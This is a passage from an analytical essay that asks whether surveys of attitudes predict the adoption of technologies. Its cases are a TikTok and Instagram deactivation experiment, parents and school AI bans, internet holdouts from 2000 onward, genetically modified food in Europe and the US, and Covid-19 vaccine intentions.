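value of using it = *u*(1, *X*) − *p* − *u*(0, *X*)

value of its existence to a user = *u*(1, *X*) − *p*

She is in a trap if the value of using it is positive and the value of its existence is negative. That can happen only if *u*(0, *X*) is negative, meaning that other people's use makes her worse off when she stays out. Subtracting the first value from the second gives *u*(0, *X*), which for the average TikTok user is:

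−$24 − $55 = −$79

By this estimate, being the only student off TikTok for four weeks would be $79 worse than having nobody on it for that time. Students who did not use TikTok would have paid a fairly similar amount, $65 on average, for others to leave.

Economists who measure only the value of using a product would miss the trap. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average value of Instagram at $91 a month, based on a survey of 19,923 American social media users. It holds other people's use fixed, so its figure is comparable to the students' $47 and does not show whether users are glad that Instagram exists.

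Dislike of technology in general does not seem to explain the result. The researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, and the average user put a positive value on their existence. Only 5% of students would have preferred a world without them. Addiction alone does not easily explain why the value turns negative when everyone leaves, because a student who cannot stop scrolling would have the same habit whether or not her friends left. It may still explain part of the $55 she asks for to leave an app that does her no good, as *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) attributes about a third of social media use to addiction. When the researchers asked users who wanted a world without Instagram why they stayed, 76% mentioned fear of missing out and 11% addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%.

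The result is less secure for Instagram than for TikTok. The median Instagram user valued its existence at $10, so the negative average came from a minority with strong objections. Only 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study, compared with 57% of TikTok users. Of the Instagram users who agreed, 57% wanted a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused, which makes the share across both groups about 47%. Three quarters of the TikTok users in the final sample were women, and all were students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, says that older users and children may have quite different preferences.

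The researchers told students that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of their university signed up. No university reached that threshold, so no deactivation took place, and the researchers concede that their wording came close to deception. Instagram users on average put the chance of reaching the threshold at 45%, so many must have treated the choice as partly hypothetical. Users who thought it more likely did not value the platform's existence more highly, which is some reassurance that the doubters did not produce the result.

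### Whether support would survive a real ban

People who want a short break from a platform may not want it banned permanently. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for everyone on campus to leave the platform for four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for the break and 57% said they would prefer a world without the platform, so neither question is a reliable substitute for the other.

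A voluntary ban would also be hard to maintain. TikTok users still wanted to be paid $39 on average to leave, even when other participants had offers to leave too. Many students who were glad to see everyone go would therefore be tempted to return, which would put pressure on the rest to do the same. This supports enforcing a ban, and the policy brief also favours regulating the features that make people afraid to stay away.

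Enforcement matters for parents too. The question they answered described a world where no student was allowed to use AI, but a school can block a chatbot only on its own network, not at home. In the payoff table, a family that obeys a ban while others ignore it gets the worst outcome, −4. A parent could sincerely prefer a school without AI and still oppose a ban that they expected other families to break.

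Real rules also have to specify what they cover. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 202 parents about two educational products. 56% supported banning Photomath, which solves maths problems, and 39% supported banning Khanmigo, which tutors students through them. Parents' bids rose with peer use at a similar rate for both. Support for banning "AI" could therefore shrink if a school proposed banning a particular tutor.

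Australia's ban on social media for under-16s has been in force since December 2025. In the opinion article *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, Popa-Wyatt (2026) argues that such bans are failing because they restrict children instead of the systems that harm them. Britain is nevertheless committed to its own restrictions for spring 2027, and several other countries are considering them. Whether parents would remain in favour of a ban is a separate question, which schools that ban AI could help to answer by polling the same parents before the ban and a year later.

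### Chatbots with weaker peer effects

Schoolwork is unusually competitive because one student's better essay can make another's look worse. An adult who asks a chatbot for a recipe doesn't pressure the neighbours to do the same. If other people's use leaves non-users no worse off, *u*(0, *X*) is zero and the two values in the formula are equal. Voluntary use is then evidence that people are glad to have the product, provided they judge its benefits correctly.

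People competing for jobs and promotions are in a situation closer to the parents'. An applicant may use AI to write cover letters because other applicants do, and an employee may use it for fear of looking less productive than colleagues who do. Some adults are probably in a trap at work but not at home, even if they use the same chatbot in both places.

Worries about society, which accompany rising chatbot use, could also satisfy the formula without any peer pressure. Someone who thinks widespread AI use will destroy jobs may expect to suffer whether or not she uses a chatbot herself, so she could find hers useful and still prefer that nobody had one. A general survey cannot distinguish her from a parent who fears his child will fall behind. Researchers could tell them apart by having adults bid for a chatbot at several levels of peer use, as the parents did. If she uses hers only for convenience,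 her bid should stay the same however many other people have one.

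## Internet holdouts in 2000 and what they did later

Forecasters can check what people said about the internet in 2000 against how many eventually used it, which they cannot yet do for chatbots or AI companions. In 2000 about half of American adults were offline, and most of them told Pew they did not expect to get access. By 2026, 97% of adults used the internet.

### What non-users said in 2000

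Pew interviewed 2,503 adults by telephone in April 2000 and asked the 1,158 who had no internet access about their plans. Lenhart (2000), in *Who’s Not Online*, reported these answers:

| Expect to get internet access? | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| Definitely will | 12% |
| Probably will | 29% |
| Probably will not | 25% |
| Definitely will not | 32% |

The other 2% presumably gave no answer. In total, 57% expected to stay offline, and Lenhart concluded that the rapid growth of the previous few years would slow.

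Just over half of non-users (54%) thought the internet was dangerous, 39% thought it too expensive and 36% found it confusing. But those who said they definitely would not go online were no more likely to call it dangerous (52%), according to the main report, Pew Research Center's *Who's Not Online*. They differed much more from non-users as a whole in whether they saw any use for the internet. Only 19% felt they were missing out, compared with 39% of all non-users.

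### The follow-up survey

Pew Research Center surveyed another 1,294 non-users in spring 2002 for *The Ever-Shifting Internet Population* (2003). By then 58% of adults were online, but 56% of the remaining non-users still expected never to go online, while 40% expected that they would. As major reasons for staying offline, 52% gave a lack of need or desire, 43% gave worries about pornography, credit card theft and fraud, and 30% gave cost. Fear was also common among internet users, 46% of whom agreed that the internet was dangerous, compared with 56% of non-users.

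Only 14% of non-users said they would like to go online, so many of the 40% who expected to go online did not particularly want to. An insurance agent interviewed for CBS News' *'Netless By Choice'* in 2000 was in this position. He stayed offline to spend time with his two toddlers, but he did not want them to grow up computer-illiterate and thought "eventually it will come to a point we'll have to have it".

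Some non-users had already tried the internet and given it up. They made up 13% of non-users in 2000 and 17% in 2002. Most had not rejected the technology. In 2000, 21% of them said they no longer had a computer and 14% had changed jobs, while 9% had found the internet uninteresting or useless and 8% had left over privacy. In 2002, 63% of these former users expected to return. At least 27% of current users had themselves gone offline for an extended period before coming back.

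The 2002 answers also suggest that some refusers had changed their minds. In April 2000, 51% of adults were offline, so the refusers were 0.57 × 51 ≈ 29% of all adults. If they had all stayed offline while other people joined, they would have made up 29 of the 42 percentage points still offline in 2002, or 69% of non-users, but Pew found 56%. Deaths among older refusers may explain some of the difference, and the wording of the 2002 question may too. It asked about using "the Internet or email someday", which a person could do at a library without getting access at home.

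Growth had nearly stopped by the time Pew published these results. The share of adults online had stayed between 57% and 61% since October 2001. Pew suggested this could be because of a weak economy, or because people were dropping out about as fast as others were joining. It also said adoption might have peaked, and warned that universal access might not be feasible in the near future.

### The ceiling implied by people's plans

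If everyone who expected to go online had done so, and everyone else had stayed out, internet use would have stopped rising at a level that the 2000 survey makes easy to calculate. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026) gives the share of adults online in each year, averaged over all of that year's surveys. In 2000 it was 52%, which left 48% offline, and 41% of non-users expected to join:

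52 + 0.41 × 48 ≈ 72%

| Year | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults online | 52% | 59% | 63% | 71% | 74% | 76% | 84% | 86% | 93% | 97% |

Actual use passed the ceiling in 2007. Starting instead from the April 2000 survey's figure of 49% of adults online gives a ceiling of 70%, which use passed in 2006. Counting only the people who said they "definitely will not" go online changes the date much more. If only they had stayed offline, the ceiling would have been 100 − 0.32 × 48 ≈ 85%, which use did not pass until 2015.

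The 2002 answers give a ceiling of 58 + 0.40 × 42 ≈ 75%, which use passed in 2009. Counting only the non-users who wanted to go online, 16% in 2000, gives a ceiling of about 60%, and use was above that by 2003. Expectations were therefore a better guide than desires, though both were much too low in the long run. The refusers of 2000 were about 27% of all adults, but only 3% of adults were offline in 2026.

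Pew switched these surveys from telephone to web and mail in 2023, then added telephone interviews back in 2024. These changes could slightly affect the most recent figures, but all the crossings above happened while Pew was still surveying by telephone.

### Did the refusers change their minds?

Internet use can rise past the ceiling even if no refuser goes online. Suppose that 25 out of 100 adults refuse to use the internet. If ten of them die and ten 18-year-olds who are already online take their place, the share online rises by ten points. This generational replacement matters here because 81% of the people who said they definitely would not go online were over 50.

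Calculating a separate ceiling for each age group shows how much it may have mattered by 2007.

| Age group | Online in 2000 | Non-users in 2000 who expected to join | Implied ceiling | Online in 2007 | First year at 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 70% | 65% | 90% | 89% | 2002 |
| 30–49 | 61% | 65% | 86% | 85% | 2004 |
| 50–64 | 46% | 37% | 66% | 71% | 2009 |
| 65 and over | 14% | 15% | 27% | 35% | 2021 |

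In 2007 the two younger groups were just below their ceilings and the two older groups were above theirs. Both older groups had gained members since 2000 who were more likely to have used the internet all along. For example, a woman who was 45 and online in 2000 counted towards the 50–64 group in 2007. Fox, Rainie and colleagues (2001) had predicted this effect in *Wired Seniors*. They found 51% of people aged 50 to 64 online, compared with 15% of people over 65, and expected the younger group to keep their access when they retired. The older groups' rise above their ceilings is therefore weak evidence that refusers had gone online.

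Following people with the same birth years avoids most of this problem. Pew Research Center's *Offline Adults* found that 56% of people aged 65 and over were online in 2013, four times the share in 2000. Among those born in 1936 or earlier, nearly all of whom were already 65 in 2000, the share was only 38%. That is still above their ceiling of 27%, but deaths could explain the excess if the people expected to be online were about two thirds more likely than the rest to survive those 13 years. This is quite possible, since they were probably the youngest and richest of the group.

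*Age-Cohort Differences in Longitudinal Associations Between the Rate of Internet Use* (Raichur, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a study that follows older Americans over time. Among people aged 51 and over in 2002, internet use rose from 30% that year to 53% in 2016. In Pew's 2000 survey, at most 26% of non-users over 50 planned to get access. If the same share of non-users in the 2002 sample had gone online, use would have reached at most about 48%. The difference of about 5 points is small, and deaths among non-users may have contributed to it here too.

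The evidence is better for people who were young enough in 2000 that few have since died. About 14% of Americans in their thirties and forties were offline in 2000 and did not expect to join, so the ceiling for that group was 86%. In 2021, 96% of Americans aged 50 to 64, who had been 29 to 43 in 2000, were online. Even if every willing person had gone online by then, roughly seven in ten of the holdouts must have done so too. They took a long time, however. In 2019, 88% of Americans aged 50 to 64 were online, barely above the ceiling, and the next survey followed the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many everyday activities moved online.

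None of these comparisons matches a person's plan with what the same person did. *Getting Serious Online* (Horrigan and Rainie, 2002) came closest, because Pew interviewed the same 1,501 people in March 2000 and March 2001. The share online rose from 46% to 57%, so at least a fifth of the non-users had joined within a year. That is more than the 12% of non-users who said in April 2000 that they definitely would go online, but well below the 41% who expected to join eventually. The newcomers could all have been people who had planned to go online, but nobody can check because the April survey used a different sample.

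### A different internet

Holdouts who later went online may not have been wrong about the internet they refused in 2000. At that time, going online usually meant using a slow telephone connection and an expensive computer. In *A longitudinal investigation of personal computers in homes*, Venkatesh and Brown (1998) put the price of a home computer at $1,000 or more, about five times that of a television. In March 2000, 1% of adults had broadband at home, compared with 51% in September 2007. Smartphones later let people go online without owning a computer. In terms of Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility, people had stated an intention about one target, and researchers later measured behaviour towards another.

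Staying offline also became harder. *Are Internet non-users a volunteer underclass?* (Lebo, 2017) gives the example of the Social Security Administration, which by then offered application forms for some basic benefits only online or at an office. A retired person who had seen no need for the internet in 2000 might later have needed it to avoid a trip to that office. People who go online for this reason, like parents who buy AI so that their children can keep up, may not be glad the technology exists.

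### What refusal predicted

The groups whose non-users were most reluctant in 2000 did go online later. Non-users over 65 were the least likely to expect to go online, and their age group didn't reach 75% online until 2021, a level that adults under 30 had reached in 2002. Only 27% of non-users without a high school diploma wanted to go online, compared with more than half of those who had been to college, and 29% of adults without a diploma were still offline in 2019. But older adults and those without a diploma were already far behind in 2000, so a forecaster who looked only at use at the time would have predicted the same order.

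Race is a more revealing test because white adults were more likely to be online already, but white non-users were less likely to plan to join them. In 2002, 62% of white non-users expected never to go online, compared with 39% of Black and 38% of Hispanic non-users. Yet internet use reached 75% among white adults in 2007 and among Black adults only in 2012. Pew Research Center noted in 2003 that circumstances, more than a lack of desire, held back the non-users who expected to join, and it recommended making computers and internet access more affordable. Willing people who could not afford access went online later, as the theory of planned behaviour would predict.

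Refusal may also be reliable over short periods. Venkatesh and Brown telephoned American households about buying a home computer and called again six months later. People who had not intended to buy one kept to their plans more closely than those who had intended to. Pew asked today's chatbot non-users about a 12-month period, which is much closer to six months than to "ever".

The people most willing to adopt a technology tend to do so first, so refusal rates can be high among those who remain even while adoption continues. In 2013, when 15% of adults were offline, 92% of them told Pew they were not interested in starting. Lebo reports that 8% of Americans were offline in 2017 and that 62% of them thought it "not likely at all" that they would go online within a year. The number of people offline continued to fall despite these responses.

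In 2000, Lenhart made a much better long-run forecast by considering non-users' ages along with their refusals to go online. Most young non-users planned to get access and most older ones did not, so she expected internet use to match telephone use, which was then 94%, "perhaps in a generation". Internet use reached 93% in 2021 and 95% in 2023.

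## Genetically modified food in Europe and the United States

Internet use eventually far exceeded what people's answers to Pew had suggested. Genetically modified (GM) food is a harder case for forecasters, because many people distrusted it in both Europe and the United States, but the outcomes were opposite. GM food comes from plants or micro-organisms whose genes scientists have altered, for example to help a crop survive a weedkiller. American farmers began planting GM crops widely in 1996, and within five years almost every American had eaten ingredients made from them. By then, European supermarkets were removing such ingredients from their own-brand products, and GM food is still rare on their shelves.

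### Similar doubts, opposite outcomes

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Pew Research Center asked people in 20 places whether GM food was safe to eat. *Many publics around world doubt safety of genetically modified foods* (2020) reports medians of 48% who called it unsafe, 13% who called it safe and 37% who said they did not know enough to judge. Americans were more likely to call it unsafe than the British, the Dutch or the Swedes, according to country figures in an article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website about biotechnology.

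The Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, has a longer record. It asked whether GM food should be encouraged, and the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) reports the share who agreed, excluding people with no opinion.

| Country | Support, 1996 | Support, 1999 | Support, 2010 | Call GM food unsafe, 2019–20 | GM crops around 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
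| Spain | 66% | 58% | 35% | 47% | Grown |
| Netherlands | 59% | 53% | 30% | 29% | Not grown |
| United Kingdom | 52% | 37% | 44% | 31% | Not grown |
| Italy | 51% | 42% | 24% | 62% | Not grown |
| Germany | 47% | 42% | 22% | 48% | Banned |
| France | 43% | 28% | 16% | 54% | Banned |
| Sweden | 35% | 33% | 28% | 34% | Not grown |
| United States | – | – | – | 38% | Grown |

Some of the differences in Pew's figures come from how many people declined to judge. Half of the Dutch declined, compared with a third of Americans. Among people who gave an opinion, about 58% of Americans and at least 58% of the Dutch called GM food unsafe. Even on this measure, the two publics were about equally doubtful, although Americans were eating GM ingredients every day.

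The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks farmers about their seed. Its *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* puts herbicide-tolerant varieties at 17% of soybean acres in 1997 and 68% in 2001. In June 2026, USDA found GM varieties on 95% of soybean acres, 92% of corn acres and 94% of acres of upland cotton, the main American type. In 2009, farmers in six European countries planted about 95,000 hectares of GM crops, or about 0.07% of the world total of 134 million hectares. By the early 2020s, only Spain and Portugal still grew any.

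Pew asked its question after Americans and Europeans had eaten different food for two decades, and that difference may have partly shaped the answers. Earlier opinion matched what happened more closely. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* (2000) concluded that awareness and acceptance had generally been higher in the United States, Canada and Australia than in Europe. But a forecaster using the 1996 Eurobarometer would still have made serious mistakes. In Britain, the Netherlands and Spain, more than half of the people with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food, but supermarkets there still dropped it.

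Changes in American opinion were no better a guide to adoption. In 2018 Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults thought GM food was worse for health than other food, up ten points from 2016. The Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food is unhealthy* (2020) reports that the figure was 51% in October 2019. Throughout those years, more than 90% of the country's soybeans were GM varieties.

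### What shoppers did when they had a choice

Three kinds of evidence show how Europeans behaved when offered labelled GM food. The cleanest comes from France, where Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004), in *Do Consumers Really Refuse To Buy Genetically Modified Food?*, had a demographically representative sample of consumers bid for food products that differed only in their GM content. The bids were real, like the parents' bids for Claude subscriptions.

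Of these shoppers, 35% would not buy the GM products. Another 23% were indifferent to the GM content or preferred it, and 42% would buy if the price was low enough. GM products could therefore have attracted at most 23% of the sample at equal prices and 65% with a large enough discount.

In the Eurobarometers of 1999 and 2002, 28% of French people with an opinion supported encouraging GM food. Counting the other 72% as people who would refuse to buy it would have overestimated refusal by a factor of two. The 28% is close to the 23% who needed no discount to buy it. The samples and questions differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the polls were a fair guide to demand at equal prices. As Ajzen and Fishbein's principle of compatibility would predict, they were a poor guide to demand at a discount because they did not mention price.

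Differences between the participants probably do not explain the gap. *De l'opinion publique aux comportements des consommateurs* (Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux, 2003) describes an opinion survey run alongside the bidding, and both samples were demographically representative. Noussair told Just Food, a trade publication, that a survey captures someone "in the role of a voter, not in the role of a consumer". LaPiere similarly thought that questionnaires suit questions such as how someone will vote. On that reading, the French answers were a sound guide to what people wanted the law to allow, but a poor guide to what they would buy.

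In an experiment that Tally describes for Purdue University, the same researchers tested whether consumers did not care about GM ingredients or just did not read about them. Most people missed the information on the packet. Sales of a labelled product can therefore overstate how many buyers have accepted its GM content. The bidding experiment avoided this problem by drawing attention to that content.

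John Knight and colleagues at the University of Otago in New Zealand ran a field experiment using roadside fruit stalls in New Zealand, Sweden, Belgium, France, Germany and Britain. According to *Acceptance of GM Food* (2007), from ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology, the stalls offered fruit labelled as organic, conventional or "spray-free genetically modified", although all of it was conventional. The researchers varied the prices to see how each label's share of sales changed. They focused mainly on the case they thought most likely in a real market, with organic fruit at a premium and GM fruit at a discount.

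The Fish Site reports that many more people bought fruit labelled GM than surveys of buying intentions implied. The team's own account, Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice*, compares the sales with a Eurobarometer in which 36% of people said they would definitely or probably buy GM food if it were cheaper. That question is about buying under a stated condition, so it is a better match for a purchase than a question about whether to encourage GM food. In 2005, 27% of all Europeans surveyed wanted to encourage it.

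The stalls offered an unusually attractive kind of GM food. Shoppers can understand the benefit of avoiding pesticide sprays, whereas the GM soybeans and maize that farmers were growing mainly benefited the farmers. The customers were also buying one punnet of fruit from a stranger, with no newspaper or campaign group warning them about it.

British shoppers had faced a more realistic choice a decade earlier. From February 1996, the supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled as GM and cost less per gram than ordinary purée. At first the GM purée outsold the ordinary kind in many shops, but sales fell sharply in the autumn of 1998, after the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Shoppers had bought about 1.8 million tins by early 1999, and the supermarkets withdrew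 the purée that year.

Its early success is good evidence that many shoppers would knowingly buy GM food when it was cheap, although some may not have read the label. But shoppers lost this willingness during the controversy. Support for GM food in Britain fell by 15 points between the 1996 and 1999 Eurobarometers, so opinion and sales both declined. A forecaster who relied only on sales up to 1997 would have missed the risk of this decline.

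### How distrust took effect through gatekeepers

GM food left European shops mainly because retailers and regulators removed it before most shoppers could refuse it.

GM food reached Europe at a bad time. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. The first shipments of American GM soybeans arrived that autumn, mixed with conventional beans, so food companies could not easily tell shoppers which products contained them. A North London woman quoted in the Sentience Institute's history of GM food summed up the mood that year, saying, "The minute they tell you not to worry about something, you worry." Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and several newspapers campaigned against the new foods, directing much of their pressure at supermarkets.

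A supermarket can have good reason to drop an ingredient that most of its customers would accept. Suppose, with invented figures, that it earns 6p on a cake made with GM soya and 5p on one made with conventional soya, which costs more. If 100 customers buy the conventional cake, the shop earns 500p. The GM cake earns more only if at least 84 of them still buy it:

84 × 6p = 504p, but 83 × 6p = 498p

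The shop should therefore switch once 17 in 100 customers would refuse the GM cake. The threshold is lower if those customers would take all their shopping elsewhere. In the French experiment, 35% refused GM products, which is more than enough to justify the switch, even though the other 65% would have bought them at some price. Most shoppers don't read labels, but a retailer has to plan for the possibility that campaigners might tell them what is in the cake.

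Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998. Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and Tesco announced similar policies in 1999, so shoppers who wanted cheaper GM food soon had nowhere to buy it.

Governments acted in the same period. The EU approved no new GM crops from October 1998 until May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would oppose further approvals until stricter rules on labelling and tracing were in place. Under the voting weights of the time, they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, where ministers from each country meet. An approval there needed 62 votes, so it could not pass if all five objected:

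87 − 30 = 57

The European Commission could legally have pushed approvals through but chose not to. In the five countries, support for GM food in 1999 ranged from 21% in Greece to 42% in Italy. Most people with an opinion in Spain, Finland and the Netherlands supported it, but the pause applied there too. The outcome depended on opinion in enough countries to block a vote, which an average of European opinion would have hidden.

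The pause ended after the new rules took effect in April 2004. Food companies now had to label any food with GM ingredients, even highly refined oils that no longer contained modified DNA. The only exemption was for ingredients whose GM content was accidental and no more than 0.9%. Retailers did not bring GM food back once they were allowed to sell it, because they had promised customers to keep it out and a label would have made any change of policy obvious.

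The promises also gave other people a stake in the outcome. *Opposition to transgenic technologies*, an article on why the opposition succeeded, argues that separate markets for GM and conventional crops created new interests among farmers and whole countries. A country that exports food to Europe may avoid growing GM crops to protect those sales, whatever its own citizens think of the technology.

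Shoppers in Europe still consume GM crops indirectly. European farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported soya, most of it GM, and the law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Retailers removed GM ingredients from foods that would have needed a label, but were much slower to act on foods that did not need one.

### Eating GM food without knowing it

American shoppers had no GM label because US regulators decided in 1992 that GM food needed none unless it differed materially from conventional food. By 2001 almost all Americans and Canadians had eaten or drunk something made with biotechnology, according to NABC, a council of agricultural research institutions in the two countries. About a third of American corn and two thirds of soybeans were GM varieties. Cheesemakers used enzymes from modified organisms for 80% to 90% of cheese.

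Few people noticed. In a 2013 survey by Rutgers University, only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food.

A purchase reveals a preference between two products, in Samuelson's sense, only if the shopper can tell them apart. Someone who buys a soft drink sweetened with GM corn syrup reveals that she likes the drink at that price, but nothing about her view of GM corn. Similarly, someone who reads the AI summary above her search results has not necessarily chosen to use AI. The people who knowingly chose GM crops in the 1990s were farmers, and USDA's planting figures record their preferences. Their reasons for buying the seed, such as easier weed control, were not reasons for families to want the food.

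Americans with strong objections could buy organic food, since organic rules exclude GM ingredients. The rest may not have cared enough to pay more, or may not have known there was anything to avoid. Both are plausible, because American opinion on the subject was not firmly held, and weakly held opinions can be sincere and still have little effect on what people buy. When Pew Research Center let people say they were not sure of their view in 2016, 26% did. Pressed for a leaning, 58% of this group said GM food was neither better nor worse for health.

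Since 2022, federal rules have required many foods to carry a disclosure that uses the word "bioengineered" instead of "genetically modified". Research!America's survey *When it comes to your health, do you feel genetically modified foods* (2024) found that 37% of Americans considered GM food worse for health, 47% neither better nor worse, and 16% better. These views are milder than those Pew found in 2019, but a different organisation did the polling, so opinion may not have changed. Sales before and after the disclosure rule would be better evidence of consent than the previous 25 years of consumption, if shoppers noticed the new wording and knew what it meant.

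### Did regulators follow opinion or shape it?

European policy looks democratic if regulators were responding to existing distrust, but more like a self-fulfilling prophecy if their bans taught people to be afraid. Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and Vickner write that consumer opinion played a "pivotal role" in EU policy. The European Commission's 2010 report is more cautious. It notes that support for GM food tended to be highest where farmers grew GM crops and lowest where governments banned them, and says this suggests a link between private attitudes and public policies. That link could run in either direction.

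The 1996 Eurobarometer offers a partial test because it preceded the national bans. The table gives simple averages for the 15 EU members at the time, split by whether they had a ban in 2010.

| Average support for GM food | 1996 | 2010 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries with a ban in 2010 | 41% | 18% | 23 points |
| The same, without Austria | 46% | 17% | 29 points |
| Ten countries without a ban | 54% | 33% | 21 points |

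The countries that later imposed bans were already 13 points less favourable in 1996, so the bans cannot explain the whole difference. But much of this early gap was due to Austria, where support was 22% before any ban and 23% in 2010. In the other four countries with bans (France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg), the gap with countries without bans grew from 8 points to 16. The bans may have deepened distrust there, or fiercer campaigns may have produced both the bans and the fall in support.

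Support also fell by 15 points between 1996 and 1999 in Britain, which had no ban. Most of that period came before the five governments made their declaration. This supports the view that opinion moved first.

Pew's *Science and Scientists Held in High Esteem Across Global Publics* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020) found that people in places with tighter rules on GM food were more likely to say they did not know enough to judge it. About half of the Japanese and the Dutch gave this answer. Restrictions may often leave people with nothing to form an opinion about, rather than make them hostile. Russia and Poland are exceptions. Both prohibit growing GM crops, but at least two thirds of their people called GM food unsafe and fewer than one in five were undecided. According to the article republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, both governments had joined advocacy groups in rejecting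 the technology, so people may have been responding more to what officials said about GM food than to the prohibition.

Buying a product can also change people's opinions of it. *Consumer Concerns About Biotechnology* predicted that once shoppers had made a real choice about GM food, many would adjust their attitudes to support it. Most Europeans never got to make that choice, because retailers made it for them. Probably, distrust came first and led gatekeepers to keep nearly all GM food off the market, which removed the main way people might have changed their minds.

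### New rules for gene-edited plants

Europe is now relaxing some of its restrictions. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GM law covered plants made with newer gene-editing techniques, which can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted separate rules for many of these plants. Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, calls this the most radical change in EU regulation of GM organisms in three decades. According to the European Commission, the rules came into force in July 2026 but apply from 17 July 2028, and the old law covers the plants until then.

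The new law has two categories, the first for plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding. Once regulators have verified this, they treat the plant like any other. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) adds that a plant edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide cannot be in category 1. Countries may ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either kind.

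Europeans were already distinguishing between techniques in a similar way 16 years before the law did so, though this does not prove that legislators were following the polls. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55% of people with an opinion supported making apples resistant to disease by adding a gene from a wild apple, 33% supported using a gene from another species such as a bacterium, and only 27% supported GM food in general. Both apple questions mentioned that growers would need fewer pesticides, which probably raised support for both kinds.

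Concern about GM food also seems less prominent than it was. In the European Food Safety Authority's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025), 6% of Europeans mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology when asked to name their worries about food in their own words, while 28% mentioned chemical contaminants. When people who had heard of at least one food safety topic could choose up to five worries from those they knew, 25% chose GM ingredients and 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing. These questions measure how prominent a worry is, so the answers are not comparable with the 61% of Europeans who in 2010 opposed encouraging GM food. People may also worry less about GM food because shops sell so little of it, and only 37% had heard of the newer techniques.

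Opposition could grow again when the first products arrive, as it did in 1996. Shoppers would find it harder to act on this time, because category 1 rules require a label on the seed but not on the food. Farmers will be able to refuse gene-edited wheat, and millers can ask farmers what they planted, but shoppers will not be able to tell from the label whether a loaf contains it. Retailers could still require suppliers to avoid gene-edited crops, as they did with GM soya. If they do not, European sales of gene-edited food after 2028 will be as weak a sign of consent as American sales of GM food have been.

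## Covid-19 vaccines and contact-tracing apps

Before Covid-19 vaccines and contact-tracing apps were available, pollsters asked people whether they would accept a vaccine or install an app. Many people who had said they would refuse the vaccine took it, and far fewer people used the apps than had said they would. Both sets of answers predicted behaviour poorly, even though they were stated intentions about a particular act and so should have been a better guide than general attitudes to GM food were.

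### Vaccine polls and the official count

Americans' willingness to get a Covid-19 vaccine was lowest in September 2020. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Public Now Divided Over Whether To Get COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reported that 51% of adults would definitely or probably get one if it were available that day, down from 72% in May. Only 21% said they definitely would. The main objections among those who would not were side effects, a major reason for 76%, and wanting to know more about how well a vaccine would work, cited by 72%. Nobody yet knew the answer to either concern.

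Willingness to get vaccinated recovered to 60% in November 2020. By February 2021, 19% of adults had received a dose and another 50% planned to, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing Share of Americans Say They Plan To Get a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2021).

The CDC, the US public health agency, put the share of adults with at least one dose at 92.3% in May 2023 in *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* (2023). That figure is probably too high, because people are counted twice when their second dose isn't linked to their first. KFF Health News found that the CDC had recorded 55.4 million vaccinated people aged 65 and over, more than the 54.1 million people of that age in the country. In an opinion article, Amez-Droz cites a university survey of almost 25,000 people in which as many as one in four had never had a shot. The true share of vaccinated adults is therefore probably between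 75% and 92%, well above the 51% of September 2020.

A follow-up question in Pew's November survey would have produced a better forecast. Pew asked the people who would not get a vaccine how sure they were. Langer Research's *SEAN COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2020) reports that 46% of them thought they might get one once other people had and more information was available. The 53% who were "pretty certain" they would not made up 21% of all adults. If only they had held out, uptake would have reached:

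100 − 21 = 79%

This falls within the likely range. Counting only the firmest refusers also gave a better ceiling for internet use.

### What became of people who said no

Three American studies each asked a group of people whether they intended to get vaccinated, then followed up to see whether they had. KFF (2021), a health research organisation, surveyed a national sample in January 2021 and reached 878 of the respondents again in June. Siegler, Luisi and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory of COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy Over Time*, first surveyed 3,439 people between August and December 2020, almost entirely before the first public doses. Enwezor, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Changing Attitudes toward the COVID-19 Vaccine among North Carolina Participants*, followed volunteers recruited through medical centres.

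| Share with at least one dose at follow-up | Had said yes | Unsure or waiting | Had said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January to June 2021 | 92% | 54% | 24% |
| Enwezor and colleagues, winter to May 2021 | 98.5% | 80% | 53% |
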